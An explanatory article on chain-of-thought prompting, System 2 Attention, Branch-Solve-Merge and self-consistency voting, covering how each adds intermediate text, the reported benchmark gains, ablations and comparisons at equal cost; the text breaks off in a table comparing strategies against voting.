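# Chain-of-thought prompting, System 2 Attention and Branch-Solve-Merge: how they work and what their gains show

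## How a language model answers, and where extra computation can go

Chain-of-thought prompting, System 2 Attention and Branch-Solve-Merge are techniques for getting more accurate answers from a large language model, a program that learns from very large amounts of text to predict how a text continues. All three change what the model writes before its final answer, without changing the model itself. Wei, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models*, had models write out the steps of a solution. Weston and Sukhbaatar (2023), in *System 2 Attention (Is Something You Might Need Too)*, had a model rewrite the question and then answer the rewritten version. Saha, Levy and colleagues (2023), in *Branch-Solve-Merge Improves Large Language Model Evaluation and Generation*, had models split a task into parts, handle each part separately and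 combine the results. The models in those experiments are now several generations old, and many current ones write long reasoning without being asked. The old results still matter because newer models rely on the same kind of extra text.

### Choosing the next token

A language model reads and writes tokens. A token may be a whole word, part of a word or a punctuation mark, and Barolo (2026), in *From Tokens To Agents*, puts the typical vocabulary at 50,000 to 200,000 of them. Given the text so far, the model computes a score for every token in the vocabulary, and a function called softmax turns the scores into probabilities:

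p_i = exp(s_i / T) / Σ_j exp(s_j / T)

Here s_i is the score of token i, and T is a setting called the temperature. *The Token Not Taken* (Hydari and Iqbal, 2026) uses a toy vocabulary of four tokens with scores 2.5, 1.35, 1.0 and −1.0. At T = 1, their probabilities are 0.637, 0.202, 0.142 and 0.019. Greedy decoding always takes the most probable token. Random sampling draws according to the probabilities, so here it would pick one of the other three tokens in about 36% of draws. The first token's probability rises to 0.869 at T = 0.5 and falls to 0.453 at T = 2.

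The model appends the chosen token to the text and scores the vocabulary again, repeating until it produces a special end token or reaches a length limit. Greedy decoding always gives the same output for the same input if numerical conditions are controlled. Sampling can give different outputs, and one different early token can change the final answer, so a single right or wrong answer from a sampled run is weak evidence about a technique.

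A prompt is the text that the model receives. It often contains only a question, and is then called a zero-shot prompt. A few-shot prompt also contains exemplars, which are solved examples for the model to imitate. As *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) points out, exemplars do not change the model's parameters. They therefore affect only the request that contains them. In the standard few-shot prompts that Wei and colleagues used as their baseline, each exemplar consisted of a question and its final answer, and the model likewise gave its final answer with no text before it, which is called direct answering.

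### Why a written token adds computation

Between reading a token and scoring the next one, the model runs through a fixed stack of layers. Barolo gives a range from 12 to more than 100 layers, with 126 in Meta's Llama 3.1 405B. Each layer contains a small network that transforms the representation at each position separately, and an attention mechanism that brings in information from earlier positions. For attention, the layer computes three vectors at every position: a query, a key and a value. It compares the query at the current position with the keys at that position and all earlier ones, turns the comparisons into weights that add up to one, and takes the weighted average of the values. In another toy calculation by Hydari and Iqbal, on the text "refund order please", the last position puts 30.9% of its weight on "refund", 44.0% on "order" and 25.1% on itself. Softmax also produces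 these weights, and it never returns exactly zero, so an irrelevant sentence in a question keeps some influence on the result. System 2 Attention addresses this weakness.

The number of layers does not depend on how hard the question is. A model with 126 layers applies 126 layers before the first token of its answer, whether the question needs one step of arithmetic or ten. If it writes 50 tokens before the answer, it makes 50 further passes through the stack. (The work per pass is not quite constant, since attention has more positions to compare as the text grows.)

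Writing a token adds a pass, and it also lets the model reuse a result from its upper layers. Within a pass, information moves upward, so layer 40 can use what the lower layers computed at earlier positions but not what layer 100 computed there. Once the model writes a token, the choice made at the top layer becomes an input at the bottom, and the next pass can apply all 126 layers to it. If the model has written "15" as an intermediate result, the following passes start from 15 and need not work it out again. As *KV Cache Compression Through the Lens of Transform Coding* (2026) describes, the system stores the keys and values of all past tokens, so every later token can use the written "15" just as it uses the numbers in the question.

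A longer prompt also adds computation, since its tokens go through the layers too. These tokens give the model more to draw on, but it processes them in parallel. The model runs passes in sequence, each starting from the previous one's output, only when it writes tokens.

One reason Wei and colleagues gave for expecting chain-of-thought prompting to work is that a problem that needs more steps can receive more computation. *Test-time Scaling of LLMs* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2025) also mentions a formal result that intermediate tokens widen the range of problems a model with a fixed number of layers can solve. But one token from a vocabulary of 100,000 carries at most about 17 bits of information, far less than the vectors inside the network, and a wrong "15" is as available to later tokens as a right one.

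### Three places for the extra text

Let x be the question, y the final answer and z any intermediate tokens. In direct answering, the model generates y from x. In the other methods, it generates z first and then y, sometimes over several calls. A call is one request to the model, with its own prompt and output.

An example word problem from Weston and Sukhbaatar shows where z can go. Mary has three times as much candy as Megan and then adds 10 pieces. Max has 1,000 more books than Mary. Megan has 5 pieces of candy, and the question is how many Mary has. The answer is 3 × 5 + 10 = 25. The sentence about Max is a distractor, which doesn't affect the right answer but can change the model's answer.

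In direct answering, the model has to produce "25" at once. With a chain of thought, it first writes that Megan has 5 pieces, so Mary had 15 at first, and after adding 10 she has 25. The model writes the steps and the answer in one call, and it can use both the question and the steps when it produces the final number.

System 2 Attention uses the extra text to rewrite the question. A first call produces x′, here the same problem without Max. A second call receives x′ in place of x and answers it. The distractor can't affect this answer because it is no longer in the prompt, but if the first call drops a sentence that mattered, the second call cannot recover it.

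Branch-Solve-Merge splits a question into separate sub-tasks. A first call lists the sub-tasks x₁ to xₖ, further calls solve them to give y₁ to yₖ, and a last call merges these solutions into the answer y. The model writes the list, so k can vary between questions. For Mary's candy, one sub-task might be to find how much she had at first and another to find how much she added. The last call would then add the two solutions, 15 and 10. This is a toy example, and Saha and colleagues tested the method on comparing chatbot responses and writing stories, where the parts depend on each other less than the steps of most arithmetic do.

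| Method | What z contains | What the final answer draws on | Calls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct answering | nothing | x | 1 |
| Chain of thought | steps towards the answer | x and the steps | 1 |
| System 2 Attention | the rewritten question x′ | x′ | 2 |
| Branch-Solve-Merge, basic form | sub-tasks and their solutions | the solutions y₁ to yₖ | k + 2 |

The third column matters because a model keeps nothing from one call to the next. Van Duijn and colleagues describe it as a function without memory. The surrounding program must copy whatever a later call needs into that call's prompt, so splitting a method into calls also controls which text can influence each output.

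Actual experiments are less tidy than the table. When Weston and Sukhbaatar gave the original candy problem to LLaMA-2-70B-chat, a 2023 Meta model, it answered 328. It had set up equations and solved for an unknown, and along the way it turned Max's 1,000 books into 1,000 pieces of candy. Given the rewritten problem, the same model answered 25, again with written steps. So the baseline in this example already contained a chain of thought, and the experiment compared steps written from a cluttered question with steps written from a clean one.

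### "System 1" and "System 2"

Much of this literature borrows terms from psychology to describe the difference between x → y and x → z → y. *The empirical case for two systems of reasoning* (Sloman, 1996) distinguishes an associative system, which works by similarity and closeness in time, from a rule-based system, which operates on symbols. The two can produce different solutions to the same problem at the same time, and the rule-based system can suppress the associative one without switching it off completely. *Maps of Bounded Rationality* (Kahneman, 2002), a Nobel lecture, describes System 1 as fast, automatic and effortless, and System 2 as slow, serial and deliberately controlled. It credits the names to the psychologists Keith Stanovich and Richard West.

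Kahneman illustrates this with a puzzle. A bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. How much does the ball cost? Ten cents comes to mind immediately, but the correct answer is five. Kahneman reports that 47 of 93 students at Princeton and 164 of 293 at the University of Michigan answered incorrectly. He took this as a sign of how lightly System 2 monitors the output of System 1. Some psychologists doubt that there are two systems, and explain the same findings with a single system whose representations differ by degree.

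The labels mean much less for language models. "System 1" is a response with no intermediate tokens, and "System 2" is any method that generates some before responding. van Duijn and colleagues make roughly this distinction, treating zero-shot answers as fast and step-by-step methods as slow. Weston and Sukhbaatar more narrowly contrast the model's built-in attention mechanism, which they treat as automatic, with rewriting the question, which they treat as deliberate. In both cases, the same network with the same parameters produces both kinds of output. If the only test is whether intermediate tokens are present, a model that printed a row of dots before its answer would count as System 2. In Kahneman's account, System 2 also monitors System 1, but generating extra tokens does not guarantee any checking.

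### Cost, accuracy and the question of cause

There are three common ways to measure the extra computation a method uses, and a comparison that is fair by one can be unfair by another. The first is the number of tokens the model generates, which is close to what users pay for, since Saha and colleagues note that commercial models such as GPT-4 charge by the token. The second is the number of calls. Each call has to process its own prompt, so a method with many short calls may process the same material repeatedly. The third is waiting time. A model has to finish one token before it can start the next, so long outputs are slow, but separate calls can run in parallel. Five independent calls of 100 tokens each generate 500 tokens in total, but the wait may be little longer than for 100. The steps within a single chain-of-thought answer can't be run in parallel this way.

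Researchers measure the gains on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks for comparing models or methods. Accuracy is the share of questions with a correct final answer. The most common benchmark in this field is GSM8K, a collection of 8,500 grade-school math word problems with solutions, all written by people. According to van Duijn and colleagues, the largest version of GPT-3, a leading model when GSM8K appeared, solved only about 15% of the problems.

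Reasoning models, a later development, complicate the comparison with direct answering because they write long intermediate reasoning even when the prompt doesn't ask for steps. Developers train them to do this, usually by reinforcement learning, which here rewards outputs that reach a correct answer. Zhang, Lyu and colleagues (2025), in *What, How, Where, and How Well?*, give OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek's R1 as examples. They call the approach internal scaling because the model's own output determines how long the reasoning runs, without an outside procedure having to set it.

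A rise in accuracy can have several causes. In the candy problem, the removal of the distractor is the natural explanation for the change from 328 to 25, but the second answer also came from a different prompt and used more computation. Weston and Sukhbaatar also sampled at a temperature of 0.6, so even the original prompt might have given another answer on another run. Averaging over many questions and several runs reduces the effect of chance but doesn't remove the other differences. A prompt that asks for steps may also make the task clearer, or lead the model to state its answer in a form that the scoring program recognises. A method that samples several answers and takes the most common one gains from the vote as well as from the steps. A model trained further on a technique's outputs may have learned something about the task that the technique itself never supplied. To attribute a gain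 to better reasoning, an experimenter has to hold these other factors fixed or vary them one at a time.

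## Chain-of-thought prompting: showing the model worked solutions

### Rationales and scratchpads

Several years before chain-of-thought prompting, researchers trained models to write out intermediate steps. Ling, Yogatama and colleagues (2017), in *Program Induction by Rationale Generation*, collected about 100,000 multiple-choice algebra problems, each with a rationale (a written explanation leading to the answer). In one problem, the task is to find the probability of drawing two kings from a pack of 52 cards. There are 1,326 possible pairs, 6 of them pairs of kings, and the rationale uses these counts to reach 1/221. The researchers' model generated instructions that either wrote the next word of a rationale or carried out an operation such as a division, and it chose an option only at the end. It got 36.4% of the test problems right, where guessing among five options gives 20%. The baseline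 models wrote rationales as plain text and couldn't execute calculations. They did little better than guessing, and none got above 20.8%.

*Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems* (Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2021) introduced GSM8K, a set of problems that take two to eight steps to solve. The team fine-tuned GPT-3 models on the written solutions (fine-tuning is further training of an existing model for a particular task). A model with 6 billion parameters, the numbers adjusted during training, solved 20.6% of the test problems. When fine-tuned to give the final answer with no steps, it solved 5.2%. Extrapolating from their results, the team estimated that a model fine-tuned on the written solutions would need 10^16 parameters to solve 80%, more than 50,000 times as many as the largest GPT-3.

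The drop from 20.6% to 5.2% has two possible reasons. The model without steps could not write out its working before answering, and it had also learned from much less text, since its training examples contained only answers. Nye, Andreassen and colleagues (2021), in *Show Your Work*, ran a control that separates the two. They trained models to write to a "scratchpad" before answering. To add 29 and 57, a model first wrote that 9 + 7 gives 6 with a carry of 1, then that 2 + 5 + 1 gives 8 with no carry, and only then 86. Models trained this way on numbers of up to eight digits could also add some nine- and ten-digit numbers, while models trained on the sums alone failed completely at those lengths. For the control, the team took scratchpad-trained models and trained them further to answer directly. These models did no better than models that had never seen a scratchpad, so having seen the steps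 in training was not enough, and the models had to write them for each problem.

The same work contains an early case of step-by-step prompting without training. With four solved examples in the prompt, a model with 137 billion parameters evaluated 20.1% of polynomials correctly using a scratchpad and 8.8% without. But on Python programs written by people, a model fine-tuned on only 374 tasks did worse with a scratchpad (5.1% of test tasks) than without (10.3%). The scratchpad did better only after the team added about 17,000 machine-written programs to the training data. In a few-shot test on simpler programs, the scratchpad at first scored roughly zero because the model put the wrong variable name on the last line. The score rose to 26.5% after Nye and colleagues changed the scoring rule to accept that name.

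### The prompt and the main results

Wei and colleagues dropped the training and put the steps into the examples in an ordinary few-shot prompt. In their first illustration, Roger has 5 tennis balls and buys 2 cans of 3 balls each, and the question is how many he has now. The standard prompt gives only the answer, 11, while the chain-of-thought prompt first shows the steps: Roger started with 5 balls, 2 cans of 3 balls make 6, and 5 + 6 = 11. A new question follows the example: how many apples does a cafeteria have if it had 23, used 20 for lunch and bought 6 more?

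After the standard exemplar, the model answered 27. After the worked exemplar, it wrote that 23 − 20 = 3 and that 3 + 6 = 9, and gave the correct answer, 9. The worked exemplar makes the model more likely to write out intermediate steps, though the tennis ball problem contains no information about the apples. Once the model has written "3", it only has to add 6 to a number already in the text.

The tennis-ball problem was an illustration. For the arithmetic experiments, the team wrote eight other exemplars by hand, on subjects such as trees in a grove, cars in a parking lot and lollipops, and used them for four of the five benchmarks. For the fifth, Ling and colleagues' multiple-choice collection AQuA, they used four exemplars from its training set. The team tested five model families: OpenAI's GPT-3 and Codex, and Google's LaMDA, PaLM and UL2. All runs used greedy decoding. The team averaged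 LaMDA's results over five random orders of the exemplars and used a single order for the other models.

Chain-of-thought prompting raised the GSM8K score of PaLM, with 540 billion parameters, from 17.9% to 56.9%, and that of GPT-3, with 175 billion, from 15.6% to 46.9%. Codex, a model trained on computer code, had the highest score, rising from 19.7% to 63.1%. The previous record was 55%, from a fine-tuned GPT-3 combined with a verifier, a second trained model that picked the best of 100 candidate solutions to each problem. PaLM beat that record with one solution per problem and no training on the benchmark. But on AQuA, PaLM reached only 35.8%, about the same as the 2017 model, a far smaller one built for the task and able to execute its own calculations.

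The gains were largest on problems that needed several steps. GPT-3's accuracy rose from 33.8% to 91.7% on MultiArith, a set of multi-step arithmetic problems, but fell from 90.9% to 88.8% on problems with a single operation. Results on commonsense questions were mixed. When PaLM had to judge whether a sentence about sport was plausible, chain-of-thought prompting raised its accuracy from 80.5% to 95.4%, above the 84% of an unaided sports enthusiast. On CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice test of everyday knowledge, PaLM gained less than two points and GPT-3 lost six.

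The symbolic tasks were deliberately artificial. One was to join the last letters of the words in a name, so that "Amy Brown" gives "yn". With exemplars of two-word names, adding worked steps raised PaLM's accuracy on new two-word names from 7.6% to almost 100%. On four-word names, it solved 63.0% with the steps and none without them. As Wei and colleagues acknowledged, the exemplars contain a complete procedure, and the model only has to repeat it with new letters. The result is therefore evidence that a model can follow a written procedure on somewhat longer inputs than it was shown, but not that it can find the procedure itself.

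### Did the ability emerge at 100 billion parameters?

Wei and colleagues reported that chain-of-thought prompting helped only models with around 100 billion parameters or more. Smaller models wrote fluent but illogical steps and often did worse than when they answered directly. On GSM8K, the 6.7-billion-parameter GPT-3 fell from 4.0% to 2.4%, or from about 53 correct answers to 32. The team found that small models were weak at arithmetic and at applying a pattern to new symbols. They also often repeated themselves or never gave an answer the scoring program could read, so some of the drop came from the form of the output.

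The team's own results don't fit a clean threshold at 100 billion parameters. PaLM with 62 billion parameters tripled its score, from 9.6% to 29.9%, while LaMDA with 137 billion improved only from 6.5% to 14.3%. On MultiArith, the 62-billion PaLM rose from 7.3% to 73.7%. Something other than parameter count must have mattered, and the team noted that larger models had usually also received more training computation.

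*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) made this pattern part of a general claim. An ability is emergent if small models lack it and it appears once models pass a certain scale, so that nobody could have predicted it by extrapolating from the small ones. *Agentic Large Language Models* relays the main objection, from Schaeffer and colleagues, that the jump may come from how researchers measure performance. For example, suppose a problem takes five steps and a model gets each step right with probability p, independently of the others, so its chance of a correct final answer is p^5. If p rises steadily from 0.5 to 0.7 to 0.9 as models grow, that chance goes from 3% to 17% to 59%, and final accuracy seems to jump even though accuracy on each step improves steadily.

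Supporters of emergence can point to the 2022 work, which found that the jumps remained on three text-generation tasks even with metrics that give partial credit. For multiple-choice questions, *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) objects that some of the smooth metrics track how probable the correct option is, rather than whether the model can tell it from the wrong ones. That work also replaces size with pre-training loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts text. *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025) quotes its definition of an emergent ability as one that models with lower loss have and models with higher loss do not. This would at least allow for PaLM at 62 billion parameters overtaking LaMDA at 137 billion, since a smaller model with better training can have the lower loss.

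The objection about metrics can explain why the gain from chain-of-thought prompting looks sudden, but it doesn't readily explain why small models did worse with steps than without, because both prompts were scored with the same metric.

In *When Chain-of-Thought Helps and When It Hurts*, Kurtulush (2026) gave 800 GSM8K problems to three models from 2024, once with a 32-token limit for a direct answer and once with a chain-of-thought prompt and a 2,048-token limit. Accuracy for the two smallest models, with 7 and 8 billion parameters, was 68 and 60 percentage points higher with the chain-of-thought prompt.

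| Model | Parameters (billions) | GSM8K, direct (%) | GSM8K, with steps (%) | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 6.7 | 4.0 | 2.4 | Wei and colleagues |
| PaLM | 8 | 4.9 | 4.1 | Wei and colleagues |
| PaLM | 62 | 9.6 | 29.9 | Wei and colleagues |
| LaMDA | 68 | 5.7 | 8.2 | Wei and colleagues |
| LaMDA | 137 | 6.5 | 14.3 | Wei and colleagues |
| GPT-3 | 175 | 15.6 | 46.9 | Wei and colleagues |
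| PaLM | 540 | 17.9 | 56.9 | Wei and colleagues |
| Qwen 2.5 | 7 | 23.1 | 91.1 | Kurtulush |
| Llama 3.1 | 8 | 13.8 | 73.6 | Kurtulush |

The two sources used different prompts, so scores are strictly comparable only within each row. Still, a model with 7 billion parameters passed 80%, a score that Cobbe and colleagues had projected would take 10^16 parameters. Even Llama 3.2 with 1 billion parameters reached 23% with a chain of thought in *FOR-Prompting* (2025), more than double its score with direct answering. The size threshold observed in 2022 reflected how developers trained models at the time.

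*Towards Reasoning Ability of Small Language Models* (2025), however, found that recent small models did as well on GSM8K with a plain question as with a chain-of-thought prompt, or better. It attributes this to recent training, which it says has already built the reasoning in. If such a model writes out steps whenever it has room, a plain question no longer tests direct answering, which is probably why the gap appears only under a tight limit like Kurtulush's. Larger models show the same gap under a similar restriction. In *Chain of Draft* (2025), OpenAI's GPT-4o scored 53.3% on GSM8K when it wrote about one token per answer, and 95.4% when it wrote about 205.

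### Three ablations

An ablation repeats an experiment with one part removed or replaced to see whether the effect remains. Wei and colleagues ran three, each to test a simpler explanation of the gains. The figures below are for LaMDA with 137 billion parameters. SVAMP, ASDiv and MAWPS are collections of mostly easier word problems.

| What the model writes | GSM8K (%) | SVAMP (%) | ASDiv (%) | MAWPS (%) |
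|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 6.5 | 29.5 | 40.1 | 43.2 |
| Equation, then answer | 5.4 | 35.1 | 45.9 | 50.1 |
| Dots, then answer | 6.4 | 28.0 | 39.4 | 41.3 |
| Answer, then steps | 6.1 | 30.7 | 38.6 | 43.6 |
| Steps, then answer | 14.3 | 36.7 | 46.6 | 57.9 |

To test whether the steps help only because they contain the equation to solve, the team had the model write only the equation before the answer. On GSM8K, this was no better than answering directly. In one problem, Mike scores 4 points in the first 20 minutes of a ping-pong game and 25% more in the second 20 minutes. With only an equation to write, LaMDA produced 4 + 20 × 0.25 and answered 6, mixing up minutes and points. With full steps, it worked out 5 points for the second half and answered 9. Writing only the equation worked much better on the easier problem sets. On ASDiv, it raised accuracy by 5.8 percentage points, compared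 with 6.5 for full steps. Writing the steps out in words therefore seems to matter mainly when a problem is hard to turn into an equation in one go.

The row of dots tested whether extra computation is enough to improve accuracy. The model wrote as many dots as the equation had characters, and then the answer. Each dot requires a pass through the network but carries no intermediate results. Accuracy stayed at the baseline, and the team concluded that variable computation by itself does not explain the gains.

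That conclusion is sound for a model prompted in this way, but the experiment was a weak test of computation in general. The dots didn't match the amount of computation in a chain of thought. The equation for the cafeteria problem, which sets the number of dots, has 9 to 15 characters, depending on spacing, while the chain of thought has more than thirty words and symbols. A tokenizer may also pack several dots into one token. In addition, LaMDA had never learned to do anything useful while printing dots. Later experiments that trained models on filler tokens are a fairer test.

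The last ablation put the steps after the answer. The exemplars contained the same text in a different order, so the model could still use them to recall relevant knowledge or imitate a careful style, but it had to give its answer before writing any steps, and the gain disappeared. The effect is clearer on the coin-flip task than on GSM8K, where LaMDA's scores were low throughout. In the coin-flip task, the model reads a list of people who do or don't flip a coin, then says whether it is still heads up. LaMDA got 49.0% right with direct answering, 50.2% with steps after the answer and 99.6% with steps before it. This is the strongest of the three results because the content of the prompt stays nearly constant, and it rules out the idea that reading worked solutions is enough.

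The team also checked whether the gains depended on who wrote the steps. Two other members wrote their own steps for the same eight problems, and LaMDA scored 15.5% and 17.6% on GSM8K with these, against 14.3% with the originals. Exemplars drawn at random from the GSM8K training set gave about 12.6%. The writer mattered more on other tasks. On coin flips, accuracy fell from 99.6% to 71.4% with one colleague's version. When the team tried to get a model to reverse a list of five items, two members couldn't write a prompt that worked, but a third wrote one that solved the task perfectly.

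### Fifty right answers and fifty wrong ones

To see whether the steps made sense, the team read LaMDA's solutions to 50 GSM8K problems it had got right and 50 it had got wrong. Almost all the steps behind the right answers were correct. The main text lists two answers that were right by luck, while the appendix lists one. In the appendix's example, one third of 36 penguins go swimming, another third go into a cave, and the question is how many are left. The model calculated that each third was 12 penguins and gave 12 as the answer without subtracting anything.

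Of the 50 wrong solutions, 46% were nearly right. In 8% the only fault was a miscalculation, in 16% the model had put a wrong number into an otherwise good solution, and in 22% it had left out one step. The other 54% had major errors, mostly from misunderstanding the question. The small share of pure miscalculations is consistent with PaLM improving only from 56.9% to 58.6% when the team passed the equations in the steps to a calculator program.

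The near-perfect record for right answers is less impressive than it sounds, because a model will rarely hit the correct number for a GSM8K problem by accident, so right answers mostly come from right steps. Wei and colleagues warned that lucky answers are much more likely on yes-or-no and multiple-choice questions, which several of their commonsense tests use. LaMDA also solved only 14.3% of GSM8K, so most of the chains it wrote were wrong.

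### "Let's think step by step"

Within months, Kojima, Gu and colleagues (2022) showed in *Large Language Models are Zero-Shot Reasoners* that the exemplars were not essential. They used no solved examples and added only the sentence "Let's think step by step" after the question. The method calls the model twice. The first prompt contains the question and the added sentence, and the model responds by writing out its steps. The second prompt repeats the first prompt and those steps, then adds a phrase to elicit the answer, such as "Therefore, the answer (arabic numerals) is". A program then takes the first number in the model's reply. The second call is necessary because no exemplars show the model how to end its answer.

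The added sentence raised the MultiArith score of the GPT-3 model text-davinci-002 from 17.7% to 78.7%, and its GSM8K score went up from 10.4% to 40.7%. PaLM with 540 billion parameters gained about as much. On GSM8K, the single sentence did far better than eight exemplars without steps (15.6%) and somewhat worse than eight with steps (48.7%). So the model got most of the gain from chain-of-thought prompting without seeing a worked solution in its prompt. *Revisiting Chain-of-Thought Prompting* (2025) found that corrupting the worked exemplars usually made little difference with Qwen 2.5 models, and suggested that strong models may largely ignore them.

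The wording of the added sentence greatly affected accuracy. Kojima and colleagues tested sixteen sentences on MultiArith, and "Let's think step by step" did best. "Let's think" alone scored 57.5%, and "The answer is after the proof" scored 45.7%. "Abrakadabra!" scored 15.5%, slightly below the score with no added sentence, so adding words isn't enough to improve accuracy.

Some of the baselines also varied with the answer format, which can make a formatting effect look like a gain in reasoning. StrategyQA consists of yes-or-no questions that require combining several facts. With one phrase for extracting the answer, the model scored 12.7% without steps and 54.8% with them. Guessing would score far above 12.7%, which suggests that the model often failed to answer in a usable form. With the plainer phrase "The answer is", it scored 54.3% without steps and 52.3% with them. Kojima and colleagues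 sensibly reported no gain on commonsense questions. On GSM8K, the choice of phrase changed the results by about two points at most, so it does not explain the arithmetic gains.

A further test shows that models pick up the answer format of worked exemplars as well as a general habit of reasoning. Commonsense exemplars with multiple-choice answers raised accuracy on AQuA, which is also multiple-choice, from 22.4% to 31.9%. On MultiArith, where the answer is a number, accuracy with the same exemplars was only 27.0%, compared with 88.2% with arithmetic exemplars and 78.7% with the single sentence and no exemplars.

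### Least-to-most prompting

Chain-of-thought prompting works less well when the test problems are longer than the exemplars. Zhou, Schärli and colleagues (2022) addressed this in *Least-to-Most Prompting Enables Complex Reasoning in Large Language Models* by having the model first break the problem into easier subproblems. The model then solves them in order, and each new prompt includes the subproblems already solved and their answers.

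With least-to-most prompting, the model splits the last-letter task for "think, machine, learning" into three growing lists: "think", then "think, machine", then all three words. It finds that "think, machine" gives "ke", then adds the last letter of "learning" to get "keg". At each stage it only has to add one letter. With exemplars of two and three words, a GPT-3 model solved 74.0% of twelve-word lists using least-to-most prompting and 31.8% using chain-of-thought prompting. Because the least-to-most prompts were longer, the researchers also tested chain-of-thought prompts with more exemplars, but eight exemplars raised the score only to 38.4%.

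The largest difference was on SCAN, a benchmark of commands such as "look thrice after jump", which the model must translate into a sequence of actions. On a test set with longer sequences than the training set, least-to-most prompting solved 99.7% and chain-of-thought prompting 16.2%, slightly less than direct answering. Both prompting methods used the same exemplars for translating commands, so the difference came from splitting up the commands and carrying results forward. But people wrote the examples of how to split a command and chose translation exemplars that covered every kind of expression in the benchmark, so the prompts already contained much of the solution's structure. Least-to-most prompting also needs a series of calls that cannot run in parallel, because each builds on the last, whereas Branch-Solve-Merge works on its parts separately.

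### Questions left open by the early experiments

Wei and colleagues described a chain of thought as a window on the model's behaviour that suggests how it might have reached an answer. They left open which computations in the model support that answer, and whether the network is "reasoning" at all. In their ablations they changed the form and position of the text, but they did not alter a step in the middle of a solution to see whether the answer changed too, or look inside the network. When LaMDA writes 5 + 4 = 9 and then answers 9, the written sum may have produced the answer, or the network may have reached 9 some other way and written a sum to match.

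The main comparisons were also between a long output and a very short one. A model could use the same number of tokens to answer directly many times, with the most common answer taken as final. Neither Wei and colleagues nor Kojima and colleagues included that baseline in their experiments.

Outsiders also could not tell where the ability came from. Kojima and colleagues listed the lack of public information about training data as a limitation. They thought memorised answers were unlikely to explain the gains, because the gains appeared across several models and many kinds of task. Their argument does not address the possibility that the models had read many worked solutions in training and that the prompt made them continue in the same style.

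## Self-consistency and comparison at equal cost

The early chain-of-thought experiments scored one greedy answer per question. Wang, Wei and colleagues (2022), in *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models*, kept the same prompts but had the model sample many chains for each question, and took the most common final answer. If a₁ to aₙ are the final answers of n chains, self-consistency returns

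â = argmax_a Σ_i 1(a_i = a)

where 1(a_i = a) is 1 if chain i ends in answer a and 0 otherwise. Each chain gets one vote, and the program that counts the votes ignores the steps.

In one GSM8K problem, Henry stops twice on a 60-mile bike trip, first after 20 miles and then 15 miles before the end, and the task is to find the distance between the stops. With greedy decoding, PaLM subtracted 20 from 60 and answered 40. Two sampled chains got the right answer, 25. One subtracted both 20 and 15 from 60, and the other placed the second stop at mile 45 and subtracted 20. The team hypothesized that correct chains tend to agree on the answer even when their steps differ, while faulty chains are less likely to agree.

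With 40 chains per question, PaLM's accuracy rose from 56.5% to 74.4% on GSM8K and from 35.8% to 48.3% on AQuA. It rose less on commonsense questions, from 75.3% to 81.6% on StrategyQA and from 79.0% to 80.7% on CommonsenseQA. The accuracy of UL2, a 20-billion-parameter model, rose only from 4.1% to 7.3% on GSM8K. The team advised starting with five or ten chains, which give most of the benefit.

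The first chain-of-thought work did not include a baseline in which the model uses its tokens on many short answers, but a side experiment comes close. When LaMDA wrote only an equation before each answer, it scored 5.0% on GSM8K, and voting over 40 samples raised this to 6.5%. A single chain with full steps scored 17.1% with fewer tokens than the 40 equations, so voting over short answers did not replace the steps.

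### When voting helps

Suppose a question has two possible answers and each chain is right with probability p, independently of the others. For an odd number of votes n, the majority is right with probability

P = Σ_{k=(n+1)/2}^{n} C(n,k) p^k (1 − p)^{n−k}

where C(n,k) is the number of ways to choose which k chains are right. With p = 0.6 and five votes, the terms for three, four and five right chains are 0.346, 0.259 and 0.078, which add up to about 68%. With p = 0.4, the same sum gives about 32%. With 21 votes, the figures are 83% and 17%. Voting moves the result towards whichever answer the model already gives most often, and it improves no single chain.

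A benchmark average can hide the questions on which voting lowers accuracy. If each sampled answer is correct with probability 0.6 on 70 questions and 0.4 on another 30, overall accuracy is 54% with one answer per question, 57% with five votes and 63% with 21, and it approaches 70% as votes are added. Meanwhile, accuracy on the 30 harder questions steadily falls. In *Reasoning in Token Economies*, Wang, Jain and colleagues (2024) used a model of this kind to explain why measured accuracy rises smoothly with more votes and then flattens. On questions where the right answer was not the most common one, they found that accuracy fell as they added votes.

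When a question has more than two possible answers, the right one can win a vote without a majority, as long as it is more common than any other answer. If a model is right 40% of the time and its errors split evenly among six wrong numbers, the right answer wins a five-sample vote about 60% of the time, with ties broken at random. With only one possible wrong answer, it would win 32% of the time. Voting therefore tends to help more on word problems, where a wrong answer can be almost any number, than on yes-or-no questions.

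Voting can lower accuracy on many hard questions that have few answer options. *When Self-Consistency Backfires* (2026) compared a vote over 64 sampled answers with a single answer for small models, and found that voting lowered accuracy on most of the hard science problems. Neither the agreement among a few samples nor the model's uncertainty about each token predicted which problems these would be.

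Models that write long reasoning by default have a further problem, in that their wrong answers agree more often, which should make voting less useful. *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices* (Althoubi, 2026) isolated this effect by switching the reasoning mode of two Qwen3 models on and off. In all ten comparisons, two wrong answers to the same question were more likely to match with reasoning on. For the 32-billion-parameter model on MATH-500, a set of competition problems, the chance rose from 30% to 49%. But reasoning also reduced the share of questions on which fewer than half the samples were right, from 36.9% to 13.6% on average, and the two effects roughly cancelled. On MATH-500, eight votes captured about a quarter of the available improvement for both reasoning and non-reasoning models. Althoubi also tried weighting votes by various signs of confidence,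 in 280 combinations of method, model and benchmark, and none reliably beat a plain count.

### Ten calls against ten votes

A method that makes ten calls per question should be compared with a majority vote over ten chains of thought, not with a single chain, because the vote might produce the same gain. *Reasoning in Token Economies* made this kind of comparison for seven strategies, including self-consistency. The main experiments used GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on 100 questions from each of five datasets, covering mathematics, commonsense questions and HotpotQA, whose questions require combining several facts. The budget was 20 queries or 10,000 tokens per question. Twenty queries allowed 20 votes, a debate among six agents over three rounds (18 queries), or ten attempts with nine reflections between them.

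| Strategy | How it spends the extra calls or tokens | Result against voting at equal budget |
|---|---|---|
| Multi-agent debate | copies of the model read each other's answers and revise | generally behind, level on HotpotQA |
| Reflexion | the model criticises its attempt and tries again | behind, and weaker than debate |
| Plan-and-Solve, with voting | writes a plan before solving | ahead on HotpotQA, mostly behind elsewhere |
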